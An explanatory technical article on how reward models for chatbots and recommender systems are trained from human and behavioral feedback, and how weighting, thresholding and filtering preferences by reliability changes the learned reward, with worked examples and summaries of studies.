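# Weighting behavioral feedback by its reliability when training reward models

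## What is a reward learned from behavior, and why does its reliability vary?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores another system's outputs, such as a chatbot's replies, by how much people would like them. Developers train it on human feedback because nobody can write down everything that makes a reply good. The feedback may come from hired annotators who read two replies and pick the better one. It may also come from the behavior of ordinary users, who click, copy, skip, press a thumbs-up or leave. Each act is some evidence of what they prefer. Recommender systems, which choose the films, videos or products a person sees, also learn from this kind of feedback.

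These signals vary widely in reliability. A developer can account for this by giving each training example a weight, a number that multiplies its contribution to the training error, so that less reliable signals count for less. Whether this helps depends on what makes a signal unreliable.

### From feedback to reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of adapting language models to people's preferences, has three steps, described in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they optimize the language model against the reward model. The language model generates replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. A recommender instead ends by scoring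 the candidate items for a given person, ranking them, and showing the top ones.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta used both kinds of feedback for its social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward model learns from annotators' choices between two replies. Other models predict whether, after a reply, a user will continue the conversation within ten minutes, react with a heart or a thumb, or write feedback. The team relied mainly on the annotators' choices because the behavioral signals stayed noisy even after extensive filtering. It eventually kept only the predictions of continuing and of a thumbs-up, and used them only to help select generated replies for training.

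That caution has a reason. A reward model is a stand-in for what people want, and optimization magnifies its mistakes. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the ideal result of the last step as

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}(y)$ is the probability of reply $y$ before optimization, $r(y)$ is its reward, and $\beta$ is how hard the developer optimizes. Suppose two replies start out equally likely and equally good, and an error adds 0.5 to the reward of one. With $\beta = 1$ that reply becomes about 1.6 times as likely as the other. With $\beta = 10$ it becomes 148 times as likely. Nie and colleagues ran into trouble of this sort with the twelfth version of their chatbot. Their reward model for user traffic preferred its replies to the old version's 70.7% of the time, yet in the live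 test engagement per active user fell by 2.9%.

### The Bradley-Terry loss and the click loss

To turn choices between replies into scores, most reward models rely on an assumption that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each reply has a hidden reward, and the probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

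The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The difference $r_A - r_B$ is the margin. A margin of 0 means an even chance, a margin of 2 means that 88% of choices go to A, and a margin of −2 means that 12% do. Adding ten points to every reward leaves the margin, and therefore these percentages, unchanged.

Training looks for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. If $r_c$ is the reward of the chosen reply and $r_r$ that of the rejected one, the loss for a single comparison is

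$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_c - r_r)$$

This comes to 0.13 when the model scores the chosen reply 2 points higher than the rejected one, 0.69 when it scores them equally, and 2.13 when it scores the chosen reply 2 points lower.

Recommender researchers arrived at the same form from clicks. In *BPR*, Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2012) pair an item $i$ that user $u$ has clicked with an item $j$ they have not, and minimize $-\log \sigma(x_{ui} - x_{uj})$ plus a penalty on large parameters, where $x_{ui}$ is the score of item $i$ for that user. This treats a click as a preference for $i$ over $j$, not as a judgment that $i$ is good. *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a study of a small language model that learns from its users, explains that relative preferences are safer to infer from behavior than absolute judgments because behavior is a biased signal.

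Many systems nevertheless score each event alone. With $s = 1$ if the user clicked and $s = 0$ if not, and $u$ now standing for the model's score, the loss is

$$-\left[s \log \sigma(u) + (1 - s)\log(1 - \sigma(u))\right]$$

Nie and colleagues train their thumbs-up model on this loss. For a click, it reduces to $-\log \sigma(u)$, which is the Bradley-Terry loss for a comparison with an alternative whose reward is zero.

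The formulas are more alike than the data they are fitted to. An annotator has read the reply that lost, but a user whose clicks are logged may have disliked the losing item or never seen it. Rendle and colleagues acknowledge that their data mix the two cases. Their model also scores items separately for each user, whereas a standard reward model gives each reply one score for everybody.

### Four reasons to distrust a signal

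Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *You Know What You Will Like*, study ratings on the film site MovieLens and treat each one as a sum of four parts:

$$\text{rating} = a + g + t + n$$

Here $a$ is how much the film appeals to everybody, $g$ is how generously the member rates films in general, $t$ is how well the film suits that member's own taste, and $n$ is noise from the particular viewing, such as the member's mood or company that evening. The equation separates four things that people tend to lump together as unreliability.

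One reason reliability varies is that some rewards are learned from few observations. An average of two ratings can be far from the average that thousands would give. Recommenders have this problem with every new item, though what counts as few varies. *Denoising Implicit Feedback for Cold-start Recommendation* (2026) treats a short video as new if it is at most a day old and has fewer than 50,000 views. In RLHF the shortage can be extreme, because a pair of replies may get only one annotator's vote. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair, then tested a reward model before and after training. Measured against one randomly drawn vote per pair, its accuracy barely changed, from 59.01% to 59.02%. On the pairs where all three annotators agreed, accuracy rose from 66.84% to 70.86%. Unanimous pairs are also clearer, so the two tests differ in more than the number of votes, but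 a single vote per pair was plainly too unreliable to show the improvement.

Each observation may also be noisy, so that the same person answers differently when asked again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember their users, ten participants judged 75 pairs of replies a second time after three days. They preferred the same reply in 51 pairs, or 68%. They repeated their choice in 73.9% of the pairs where they had first called one reply much better, and in 58.6% of those where they had called it slightly better. These percentages are rough because there were only ten participants, but one would expect stronger preferences to be more consistent.

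The equivalent in recommender systems is the accidental click, which *From Entity Reliability to Clean Feedback* (2025) lists with clickbait as a source of false positives. Accidental clicks are scattered across items, so they matter less as more clicks are collected. More data doesn't correct for clickbait, because a misleading title can lead thousands of people to click on the same item.

People may also really differ in what they like, which is the term $t$. One member loves a film that another switches off, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that in RLHF a detailed answer can please one user and seem too wordy to another. The recorded feedback may also be selective. MovieLens members mostly rate films they chose to watch because they expected to like them, and Nie and colleagues' users often skipped the thumbs-up when the chatbot asked a clarifying question and saved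 it for the final answer.

### Four responses and one number

Suppose a chatbot has four possible responses to the same question, and users have given each of them a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down.

| Response | Thumbs-up | Ratings | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 1,000 | 60% |
| B | 8 | 10 | 80% |
| C | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| D | 30 | 60 | 50% |

The ranking of the responses depends on how the feedback is counted. By share of thumbs-up, the order is C, B, A, D. By number of thumbs-up, it is A, D, B, C, and by thumbs-up minus thumbs-down, it is A, B, C, D. A model that fits a separate score to each response with the click loss above, without weights, gives 0.41 for A, 1.39 for B and 0 for D. C has no finite score, because the loss keeps falling as its score grows.

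That looks absurd for a response with two ratings, and luck could explain C's record. A response that pleases 60% of users would get two thumbs-up from its first two raters 36% of the time, and eight or more from its first ten about 17% of the time. But B or C may also be the best of the four and simply new, and we can't tell from the counts alone which explanation is right.

D is the more instructive case, because its even split could come from any of the four sources of unreliability:

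- It may please 55% of users and have had bad luck, since a sample of 60 would then contain 30 or fewer thumbs-up about a quarter of the time.
- Every rater may be torn, and press one thumb or the other more or less at random.
- Half the raters may firmly like it and half firmly dislike it.
- Most users may like it while the unhappy ones vote more often. If 300 pleased users vote one time in ten and 75 displeased users vote four times in ten, the tally is again 30 to 30.

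Reducing D to a single "confidence" number gives the same number in all four situations. Collecting more ratings would reveal the bad luck. Asking the same people again would distinguish the torn raters, who would repeat their vote about half the time, from the divided ones, who would nearly always repeat it. Neither check would reveal that unhappy users are more likely to vote.

*Hard vs. Noise* (2025) reports that in recommender data, hard-to-predict clicks and mistaken clicks have similar predicted scores and losses, so a filter based on those numbers removes both. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports that estimated label noise in public preference datasets ranges from slight to nearly 50%, and that ambiguous prompts lead to more disagreement. Some of the estimated noise may therefore come from people who disagree for good reasons.

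Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, divide annotators' answers into those with no opinion behind them, those made up on the spot, those that result from a faulty question or a careless reading, and genuine preferences. In one dataset an annotator rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a stock offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 on a 100-point scale. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the categories call for different remedies, since one discards an answer with no opinion behind it but rewrites a faulty question. They therefore object to relying on a richer statistical model, with separate noise terms for each annotator and item, to absorb such inconsistency, though they accept that such models exist. Their argument is convincing, but their data are little guide to how common each category is, because they classified only 44 repeated ratings, all picked because the scores lay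 at least 15 points apart. Repeating a question also fails to reveal when annotators consistently interpret it differently. An annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every repeat test while answering a different question from a colleague who takes it to mean "supportive".

### Easy cases and popular cases

Weighting feedback can bias a learned reward toward easy cases or toward popular ones, which are not the same. Popular cases, in the head of the distribution, are items or types of response with many recorded interactions, while rare cases, in the tail, have few. Easy cases are those that are easy to judge, which researchers measure by a large margin between the rewards of the two options being compared, high agreement among annotators, or low training loss.

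A low average reward doesn't always mean that a prompt is hard. Nie and colleagues first looked for hard prompts by choosing those with the lowest average reward, but this selected four times too many role-play and romantic conversations. Such conversations tend to be long, and long conversations score lower regardless of difficulty. They then switched to choosing the prompts whose replies varied most in score.

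People can agree about a rare item and disagree about a popular one. Few people will ever ask how to reset a particular discontinued thermostat, but anyone who compares a reply that works with one that does not will pick the one that works. Item A has by far the most ratings of the four, and 400 people disliked it. The greeting that one annotator scored at 10, 50 and 100 is among the most common prompts.

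Having a lot of data about a film is different from the film being easy to judge, as a study of MovieLens illustrates. Chen and colleagues compared members' guesses about films they had not yet seen with recommenders' forecasts. The guesses had a correlation of 0.69 with the members' later ratings, against 0.54 to 0.59 for recommenders that the researchers trained themselves. On old, heavily rated films, the recommenders did as well as the members or better. Recommenders had more data about popular films, but a member could still be able to judge the appeal of a film with few ratings.

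Popular cases have more influence on training even without weighting. An item that many users have clicked appears in many training pairs, and Rendle and colleagues warn that it can dominate the model's updates. Weights that grow with the number of observations increase that influence, while weights that grow with agreement favor easy cases, whether popular or rare.

The four main methods for acting on reliability use different information. Thresholding drops every signal whose measured confidence falls below a cutoff. For example, a minimum of ten ratings would remove C and keep B. Bayesian shrinkage moves each estimate toward a prior value, such as the average for all responses, and moves it further when fewer observations support it. Inverse-variance weighting weights each observation by one over its variance, so precise measurements count for more than erratic ones. Agreement weighting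 gives more weight to comparisons on which annotators agree more.

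## What does a weight change in the learned reward?

Thresholding, inverse-variance weighting and agreement weighting all assign weights, although thresholding allows only 0 and 1. How the weights affect the learned reward depends on what the developer computed them from and whether the reward model is flexible enough to fit every case.

### Weights that depend only on the input

Take two replies to the same prompt, A and B, and let $p$ be the share of people who prefer A. If the model gives the pair a margin of $m$ and every vote on it has weight $w$, the average loss is

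$$w\left[-p\log\sigma(m) - (1-p)\log(1-\sigma(m))\right]$$

The slope of this loss is $w(\sigma(m) - p)$, which is zero when $\sigma(m) = p$. If 60% of people prefer A, the best margin is 0.41, whether the weight is 1 or 1,000. If the model can fit every case, any positive weight that a developer could set before seeing which reply won, such as one based on the topic of the prompt or the length of the replies, also leaves the best-fitting reward unchanged.

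They do affect how far a finite sample strays from that reward. Suppose many comparisons inform the same estimate, and each has the same variance $s^2$. Their weighted average has variance $s^2 \sum w^2 / (\sum w)^2$, while a plain average of $n$ comparisons has variance $s^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted comparisons that would be just as precise:

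$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w\right)^2}{\sum w^2}$$

With 10 pairs of weight 10 and 90 pairs of weight 1, the weights sum to 190 and their squares to 1,090, so the 100 pairs give about as much precision as 33 equally weighted pairs. If the true win rate is 60%, the standard error of its estimate rises from 4.9 percentage points to 8.5. The formula assumes that all comparisons are equally noisy. When some are noisier than others, unequal weights can make the estimate more precise, as in inverse-variance weighting.

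### A reward that depends only on length

A real reward model scores all replies with one network, so what it learns from one pair changes its scores for others, and it can't set a separate margin for every pair. Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, compare this to fitting a straight line to points from a curve. The line can't fit all the points, and the weights influence which ones it fits better.

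Suppose a reward model looks only at length and gives the longer of two answers a margin of $\theta$. Half of the pairs are easy, in the sense that people largely agree about them, and there the longer answer wins 90% of the time. In the other half, the hard pairs, it wins 40% of the time. With weights $w_E$ and $w_H$ on the two groups, the loss is lowest when

$$\sigma(\theta) = \frac{0.9\,w_E + 0.4\,w_H}{w_E + w_H}$$

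| Weight on easy : hard pairs | Fitted win rate of longer answers | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 4 | 50% | 0 |
| 1 : 1 | 65% | 0.62 |
| 4 : 1 | 80% | 1.39 |

The model can't distinguish easy pairs from hard ones, so it fits one win rate for longer answers across both groups. Equal weights produce 65%, which is wrong for both. Weighting easy pairs 4:1 produces 80%, which is closer to the true rate for easy pairs but further from it for hard ones, where longer answers win only half as often as the model predicts.

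A second parameter would help, because a model that could recognize hard prompts and use a different length effect for them would learn 90% and 40% under any of these weights. More data would not help, since these fits are already the best fits to unlimited data.

A standard accuracy test would also miss the change from 65% to 80%. Both models give the longer answer the higher reward every time, so both are right in 90% of easy pairs and 40% of hard ones. The only difference is the margin between the two answers' rewards, which has more than doubled.

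### Weights that depend on the outcome

Things change when the weight depends on which reply won. Let $w_A$ be the average weight on votes for A, and $w_B$ the average weight on votes for B. The loss for the pair is now lowest when

$$m = \log\frac{p}{1-p} + \log\frac{w_A}{w_B}$$

If the margin is meant to reflect how many people prefer A, the second term is an error in the margin. Collecting more votes or using a more flexible model does not remove it. With $p = 0.6$ and twice the weight on votes for A, the fitted win rate is 75%.

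Such weights can reverse a preference. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) asked annotators how strongly they preferred a reply, and multiplied the Bradley-Terry loss by 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". Suppose six people find A slightly better and four find B much better. The weighted votes are 6 for A and 12 for B, so the fitted win rate of A is 33%, although most people prefer it. In the dataset, each pair has one label, averaged over annotators, so such a reversal could arise only across pairs that the model treats as alike.

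Whether this is a flaw depends on what the reward is for. A developer may well want four strong preferences to outweigh six weak ones. But the reward then no longer measures the probability that a person prefers A, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes it does. Weights computed from vote splits or training loss also depend on the outcome, so they can change what the reward measures in the same way.

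### Why the size of a margin matters

A weight that changes the margins and leaves the ranking alone may look harmless. It matters once a developer trains a language model on the reward. The usual objective, which Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also use, is the average reward minus a penalty. The penalty is $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from their starting values:

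$$\max_{\pi} \sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)}\right]$$

Setting the derivative for each reply to zero, while keeping the sum of the probabilities at one, gives the formula for $\pi^*$ from the previous section, with $1/\beta$ in place of $\beta$, so a large $\beta$ now means gentle optimization. For two replies, it follows that

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(B)} \; e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}$$

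Training therefore multiplies the odds between two replies by $e^{\text{margin}/\beta}$. In the length example with $\beta = 0.5$, equal weights multiply the odds of the longer answer by 3.4, and the 4:1 weights by 16. Ackermann and colleagues use $\beta = 0.05$, which would make the multipliers about 240,000 and one trillion. Real training runs stop well short of this optimum, but they move toward it, and a larger margin strengthens that tendency.

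The same relation holds for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO defines the margin as $\beta$ times the change in the log odds between the two replies, so a weight on a pair affects the language model directly.

### Do weights still matter in large networks?

The argument so far assumes that the weighted loss has a minimum and that training finds it. With large networks, there is often no minimum. If each pair appears once, with one winner, a network with enough parameters can score the winner above the loser in every pair. It can then keep lowering the loss by widening all the margins, so the loss never reaches a minimum.

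Byrd and Lipton tested weighting in that situation by training an image classifier on 10,000 small photographs of cats and dogs, giving one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the share of test images labeled as dogs followed the weights. After 1,000 epochs, or passes through the data, they found no clear relation. On an average test image, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on the label. Models with the same class weights but different random starting values agreed 78% of the time. The first figure compares majority votes over nine runs, which smooths out some disagreement, but differences in weighting clearly mattered little by then.

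They also flipped 5% of the training labels, so that no rule could separate the true classes. The weights still had little effect, because the network could fit the flipped labels too.

A short calculation shows why the weights fade. For a large margin the loss $-\log\sigma(m)$ is close to $e^{-m}$, and

$$w\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m - \log w)}$$

A weight of 256 thus has the same effect as subtracting 5.5 from the margin, which is a large change when margins are around 3 and a very small one when they are in the hundreds. As all the margins grow, the pairs with the smallest margins dominate the loss, whatever their weights.

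Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) proved theorems about this in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. For a linear model that can separate its training data, gradient descent approaches the boundary with the largest possible gap between the classes. The weights don't change this boundary, only how fast the model approaches it. Xu and colleagues' bound on the remaining distance shrinks in proportion to $1/\log t$ after $t$ steps, so halving the distance left after a thousand steps can take a million steps. Larger weights on the examples nearest the boundary speed up convergence. If the data are not separable, the weights help determine the final solution, as in the length example.

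Xu and colleagues prove a weaker result for neural networks. With a very weak penalty on large parameters, the smallest margin relative to the size of the parameters approaches its maximum for any bounded weights on the training examples. The proof covers certain kinds of network and assumes that training eventually separates the data.

Vo (2025), in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, repeated much of Byrd and Lipton's work on a small scale, with three random starts per setting. On the cat and dog photographs, models with weights from 128:1 to 1:128 all labeled the same share of images as dogs by about epoch 230. The most useful comparison used two interlocking crescents of points, which a straight line can't separate. The weights still affected a linear model's final boundary, but a small neural network separated the crescents with every weighting.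 Vo also tested weights meant to correct for a change in the mix of images between training and testing. This test is uninformative because all the models, including one trained on data with no such change, scored around 50%, no better than guessing.

### Early stopping, regularization and soft labels

Stopping training early preserves the effect of weights, because the margins don't have time to grow. Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to recognize paraphrases. Developers normally train it on this task for three or four epochs, but the most extreme weights lost their influence only after more than 100 epochs.

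Regularization can also preserve some of the weights' effect. An L2 penalty adds the squared size of the parameters to the loss, which stops the margins from growing indefinitely. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, this penalty restored part of the weights' influence, but dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not. Vo found the same on balanced data, but on imbalanced photo data the L2 penalty made no difference.

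Byrd and Lipton point out that the effect of a 4:1 weight now depends on the strength of the penalty, which developers choose for other reasons. In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) prove that, for very wide networks trained to the end, weighted and unweighted training give different results only if the penalty is strong enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data.

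If 80% of annotators prefer a reply and the developer uses 0.8 as a soft label, the loss is lowest at a margin of 1.39, so training doesn't push the margin beyond that. But a model that can fit every target exactly doesn't have to trade accuracy on one example for accuracy on another, so the weights have no such trade-off to affect. Zhai and colleagues show this for squared loss, where the targets are also finite. In a linear model with more parameters than examples, each training step moves the parameters along directions set by the training inputs, and only one point reachable this way fits all the targets. The weights change only the path to that point. The same reasoning applies to soft labels in such a model.

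Soft labels do preserve whatever the developer puts into the target. *Command A* (2025) describes a reward model that Cohere trained this way. Its targets include 0.999 for pairs with a trusted winner and 0.5 for trusted ties, which correspond to margins of 6.9 and 0. A target of 0.6 on a doubtful pair trains the model toward a small margin, however long training lasts. If the same pair instead has one reply marked as the winner and a small weight, the margin still grows large, but more slowly.

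### Tests on language-model reward models

Most reward models train for far less time than the networks in these experiments. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that one epoch worked better than longer schedules for a 72-billion-parameter reward model. Cohere's team saw a "catastrophic collapse in performance" in the second epoch, which they attributed to memorization. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026), accuracy on new pairs peaked after one epoch, at 65% on one preference dataset and 72% on another. With longer training, the models memorized all their training pairs.

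There are exceptions. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models under many settings, and eight of their best eighteen were trained for two epochs, which is still far fewer than 230.

Reward models can therefore make the weights irrelevant, but developers usually stop training before that happens. During a single epoch, the weight on a pair mainly determines how far that pair moves the parameters. It is hard to guess from BERT how quickly this effect would fade with more epochs, since today's reward models are much larger and memorize faster.

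Ackermann and colleagues provide a direct test of input-dependent weights. As a language model trains against a reward model, its replies drift away from those on which the reward model learned. They therefore retrained the reward model on the old pairs, with more weight on replies that the current language model is likely to write. The weight for a pair of replies $a$ and $b$ is

$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(a)\,\pi_{\text{now}}(b)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(a)\,\pi_{\text{base}}(b)}$$

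and it ignores which of them won. The argument for it is the one from the length example. If the reward model can't match human preferences everywhere, it should at least be accurate on the replies that the language model now produces.

In a toy problem with a reward network of only four hidden units, retraining with these weights brought the learner close to the best possible behavior, while ordinary training stalled. In a summarization task, a large reward model stood in for human judges. A language model with one billion parameters beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time after ordinary training and 73.6% after two rounds of reweighting.

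Much of that gain came from another part of the method, which measures the KL penalty from the latest version of the language model instead of the original. In a separate comparison with one random start, ordinary training won 59.6% of the time, and training with the new penalty but no reweighting won 67.5%. Adding one round of reweighting raised this to 68.6%, and two rounds to 71.7%. Reweighting thus added about 1 to 4 points, while results for the full method varied by about 2 to 3 points between random starts.

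The weights were also very close to equal, so they probably had little effect. Raw ratios vary enormously, so Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power 0.001, which turns a ratio of a million into 1.014. Exponents up to 0.03 gave win rates between 70.0% and 74.4%, and stronger weights did not tend to give better results.

They also tested an existing variant of DPO that gives more weight to replies the current language model is likely to write. Across six combinations of model and task, the weighted version won more often than DPO in three and less often in the other three, although they describe it as a consistent improvement.

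Outcome-dependent weights have somewhat better support. Wang and colleagues trained reward models with 70 billion parameters on 6,766 pairs and tested them on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better reply higher. Weighting by strength of preference raised the score from 91.5 to 92.7. Although these weights favor clear-cut pairs, the score also rose on close calls, from 80.3 to 83.5 in the "Chat-Hard" category, which compares good replies with great ones. The score for reasoning fell from 97.9 to 96.0. NVIDIA used the same weighted loss again for the reward models in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025).

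The gain did not clearly carry over to language models. When Wang and colleagues applied the same weights to DPO, the score on Arena Hard, a test of chatbot replies, went from 52.8 to 52.9, with a margin of error of nearly 3 points. RewardBench checks only which reply scores higher, so it can't detect whether the weights distorted the gap between the two scores.

This fading does not apply to a weight of zero, which removes the example from training. Even a tiny weight leaves the network an example to fit, so Xu and colleagues' theorems require every weight to be above some positive minimum. When Byrd and Lipton removed some of the cat or dog photographs from training, the network labeled more test images as the class that remained larger, and still did so at the end of training. Giving the smaller class more weight did not restore the balance.

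## What is gained and lost by dropping weak or doubtful preferences?

Developers drop preferences below a cutoff to remove wrong labels. Unlike giving a preference a small weight, dropping it keeps its effect however long training lasts. But a correct preference can also fall below the cutoff because few people voted on it or the question was hard.

### Cutoffs on counts and stated strength

The simplest cutoff is a minimum number of ratings. For the chatbot with four responses, a minimum of 30 keeps A (1,000 ratings) and D (60 ratings) but removes B (8 thumbs-up out of 10) and C (2 out of 2). B and C had the highest approval rates, so A now ranks first with 60%.

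The cutoff keeps the developer from favoring a response because of a few lucky early votes, but B and C may well be better than A. If every true approval rate was equally likely before the votes came in, there is an 88% chance that B pleases more than 60% of users, and a 78% chance that C does. That assumption overrates new responses, since few replies please nearly everybody. Still, ten votes are evidence, and the cutoff ignores them. It also treats A and D alike once they have passed, although the standard error of D's approval rate is four times as large as A's. And if the chatbot stops offering the responses that failed, B and C will never collect the ratings they need to pass.

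RLHF teams usually fix the number of votes in advance. Wang and colleagues asked three to five annotators to compare each pair of responses. Annotators chose a number from −3, for "Response 1 is much better", to 3, for "Response 2 is much better", and could not declare a tie. The team averaged the three closest answers for each pair. They dropped the pair if these three spanned more than two points, as −1, 2 and 3 do, which removed 10% of the pairs. They also dropped it if the average rounded to zero, which removed 22% of the rest. *HelpSteer3-Preference* follows the same procedure, and Meta's team also filtered out pairs with similar responses (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024).

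When Wang and colleagues restored the pairs on which annotators widely disagreed, their best reward model's score on RewardBench fell from 93.7 to 92.7. Using all the annotators' answers for each pair, instead of the three closest to each other, lowered it further, to 92.3. The team used RewardBench scores to choose among saved versions of each model, so a one-point difference is only suggestive. Filtering also raised annotator agreement from 0.49 to 0.88 (1 is perfect agreement), but deleting disagreements always raises measured agreement.

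These tests did not restore the near-ties. Near-ties are useful because they train the reward model to give similar scores to replies that people like equally. Without them, there is less to stop the model from learning a wide margin between such replies. Cohere's soft labels for trusted ties guard against this.

### When does less noise make up for fewer examples?

Suppose all the pairs bear on one question, such as whether people prefer shorter answers, and a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels is wrong. Wrong labels cancel right ones, so the average label shows only $1 - 2\varepsilon$ of the true preference. If preferences are close to even, the number of correctly labeled pairs that would be equally informative is about

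$$n_{\text{clean}} \approx \frac{\left(\sum w\,(1-2\varepsilon)\right)^2}{\sum w^2}$$

With no wrong labels, this is the effective sample size from the previous section. In a set of 10,000 pairs, for example, one half might have 5% wrong labels and the other half might be doubtful.

| Wrong labels in the doubtful half | Keep all pairs, equal weights | Drop the doubtful half | Best weights |
|---|---|---|---|
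| 30% | 4,225 | 4,050 | 4,850 |
| 40% | 3,025 | 4,050 | 4,250 |

Dropping the doubtful half of the pairs helps when more than about 31% of that half's labels are wrong. Weighting each pair by $1 - 2\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is its error rate, works even better if the developer knows the error rates, because even labels that are wrong 40% of the time carry some information.

The calculation assumes that clean and doubtful pairs concern the same question, but often they don't. In the earlier example, longer answers won 90% of easy pairs and 40% of hard ones. Dropping the hard pairs gives a fitted win rate of 90% and a margin of 2.20, which is right for easy pairs but far too high for hard ones. Even a more flexible model can't learn the win rate for hard pairs once they are gone, and the reward model will still have to score hard prompts after training.

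A cutoff on loss can also discard real minority preferences as noise, because the loss of a pair depends on which reply won. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer A to B and a model has learned that rate. A vote for A then has a loss of 0.51, and a vote for B a loss of 0.92. A cutoff of 0.69, the loss when both replies have equal rewards, removes every vote for B. The remaining votes all favor A, so nothing limits the reward margin between A and B in further training. Recommender researchers who leave out high-loss clicks run the same risk.

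### Dropping the pairs with the highest loss

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, argue that preference pairs harm a language model when they are too hard for its capacity. They first recorded the training step after which a model reliably favored the chosen reply in each pair. Ranked by this step, 300 test pairs fell in much the same order across 40 runs with four models, so some pairs seem to be harder for all of these models.

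Tracking every step takes a lot of computation, so Selective DPO uses the loss on pairs held out of training. It splits the data in half at random, trains one model on each half with DPO, and scores each half with the model that has not seen it. Three such splits give six models and three losses for every pair. Selective DPO averages the losses, keeps the half of the pairs with the lowest averages, and trains the final model on these from easy to hard.

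The gains look large on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 pairs labeled from GPT-4's scores. They were measured with AlpacaEval 2, which uses a language model to compare replies to 805 instructions with GPT-4-Turbo's. Gao and colleagues' method raised Mistral 7B's win rate from 12.5% with ordinary DPO to 28.9%, and Llama 3 8B's from 15.5% to 25.3%. Part of this comes from longer replies, which they acknowledge their method favors. Correcting for length reduces Llama's gain from 9.8 points to 6.7. They took the scores for ordinary DPO from an earlier paper, so training details may differ.

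A more controlled comparison used the same training recipe throughout, with a reward model as the judge. Four models did better when trained on only the easy pairs than on all pairs, both on UltraFeedback and on a smaller, cleaner dataset from the company Argilla. Shuffling the easy pairs made little difference, so the benefit came from leaving out the hard pairs, not from the order.

Gao and colleagues tested whether the hard pairs were simply mislabeled by reversing the labels of the hardest 40% in the Argilla data. Performance still dropped, and they conclude that label noise is not the main cause. But reversing a whole group of labels helps only if more than half of them are wrong. If 30% were wrong, the reversal would make 70% wrong, so the hard pairs could still contain many wrong labels.

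Gao and colleagues give examples of both correct and apparently wrong labels among pairs with higher loss. Near the 60th percentile of loss, where performance began to decline, they found correct labels on demanding tasks. One pair asks for the sum of 62,944,725 and 438,869,736,559,012, and the chosen reply gives the correct answer. This pair is hard for the model, but an annotator with a calculator could judge it in seconds. Among the three hardest pairs, however, Gao and colleagues consider two mislabeled. In the three easiest pairs, the rejected reply is effusive baby talk. In one of the hardest, a reply of that kind is chosen over a plain "Yes." A high loss can thus mark a pair whose label departs from the pattern of the other labels, as a minority vote does.

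Among Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes trained on the Argilla data, the best share of pairs to keep, starting from the easiest, rose with model size, from 64% at 3 billion parameters to 81% at 14 billion. A cutoff that suits one model can therefore be too strict for a larger successor. If that trend continues, the much larger models that leading companies train should need little filtering of this kind.

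### Keeping the pairs with the smallest reward gap

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend nearly the reverse. They rank all pairs by the implicit reward gap, which is the margin a DPO-trained model gives the chosen reply over the rejected one, and train only on the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps.

Qi and colleagues reason from the slope of the loss, which is proportional to $\sigma(-\text{gap})$, leaving aside the scale factor in DPO. This value is 0.5 when the gap is zero and 0.05 when it is 3, so a pair that the model already gets right by a wide margin changes the model little. The argument is about the model being trained, but Qi and colleagues measure gaps with a different model, a Llama 3 model that has already been through preference training.

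The argument also assumes that gaps are positive. A negative gap means the model prefers the reply that lost, and the slope keeps growing as the gap becomes more negative, reaching 0.95 at −3. Qi and colleagues call such gaps undesirable, yet their ranking puts the most negative ones first. If their Llama model disagrees with at least a tenth of the labels, it will disagree with the label on every pair they select. Some of those labels will be right and instructive, and others will be mistakes.

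The selection nevertheless works better than chance. Qi and colleagues trained reward models with 2 billion parameters on four datasets and obtained these RewardBench scores:

| Dataset | Smallest gaps (10%) | Random 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP (votes on Reddit) | 70.6 | 68.8 | 70.1 |
| Skywork | 75.9 | 71.9 | 78.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 73.3 | 70.2 | 73.9 |
| RLHFlow | 75.2 | 73.9 | 75.6 |

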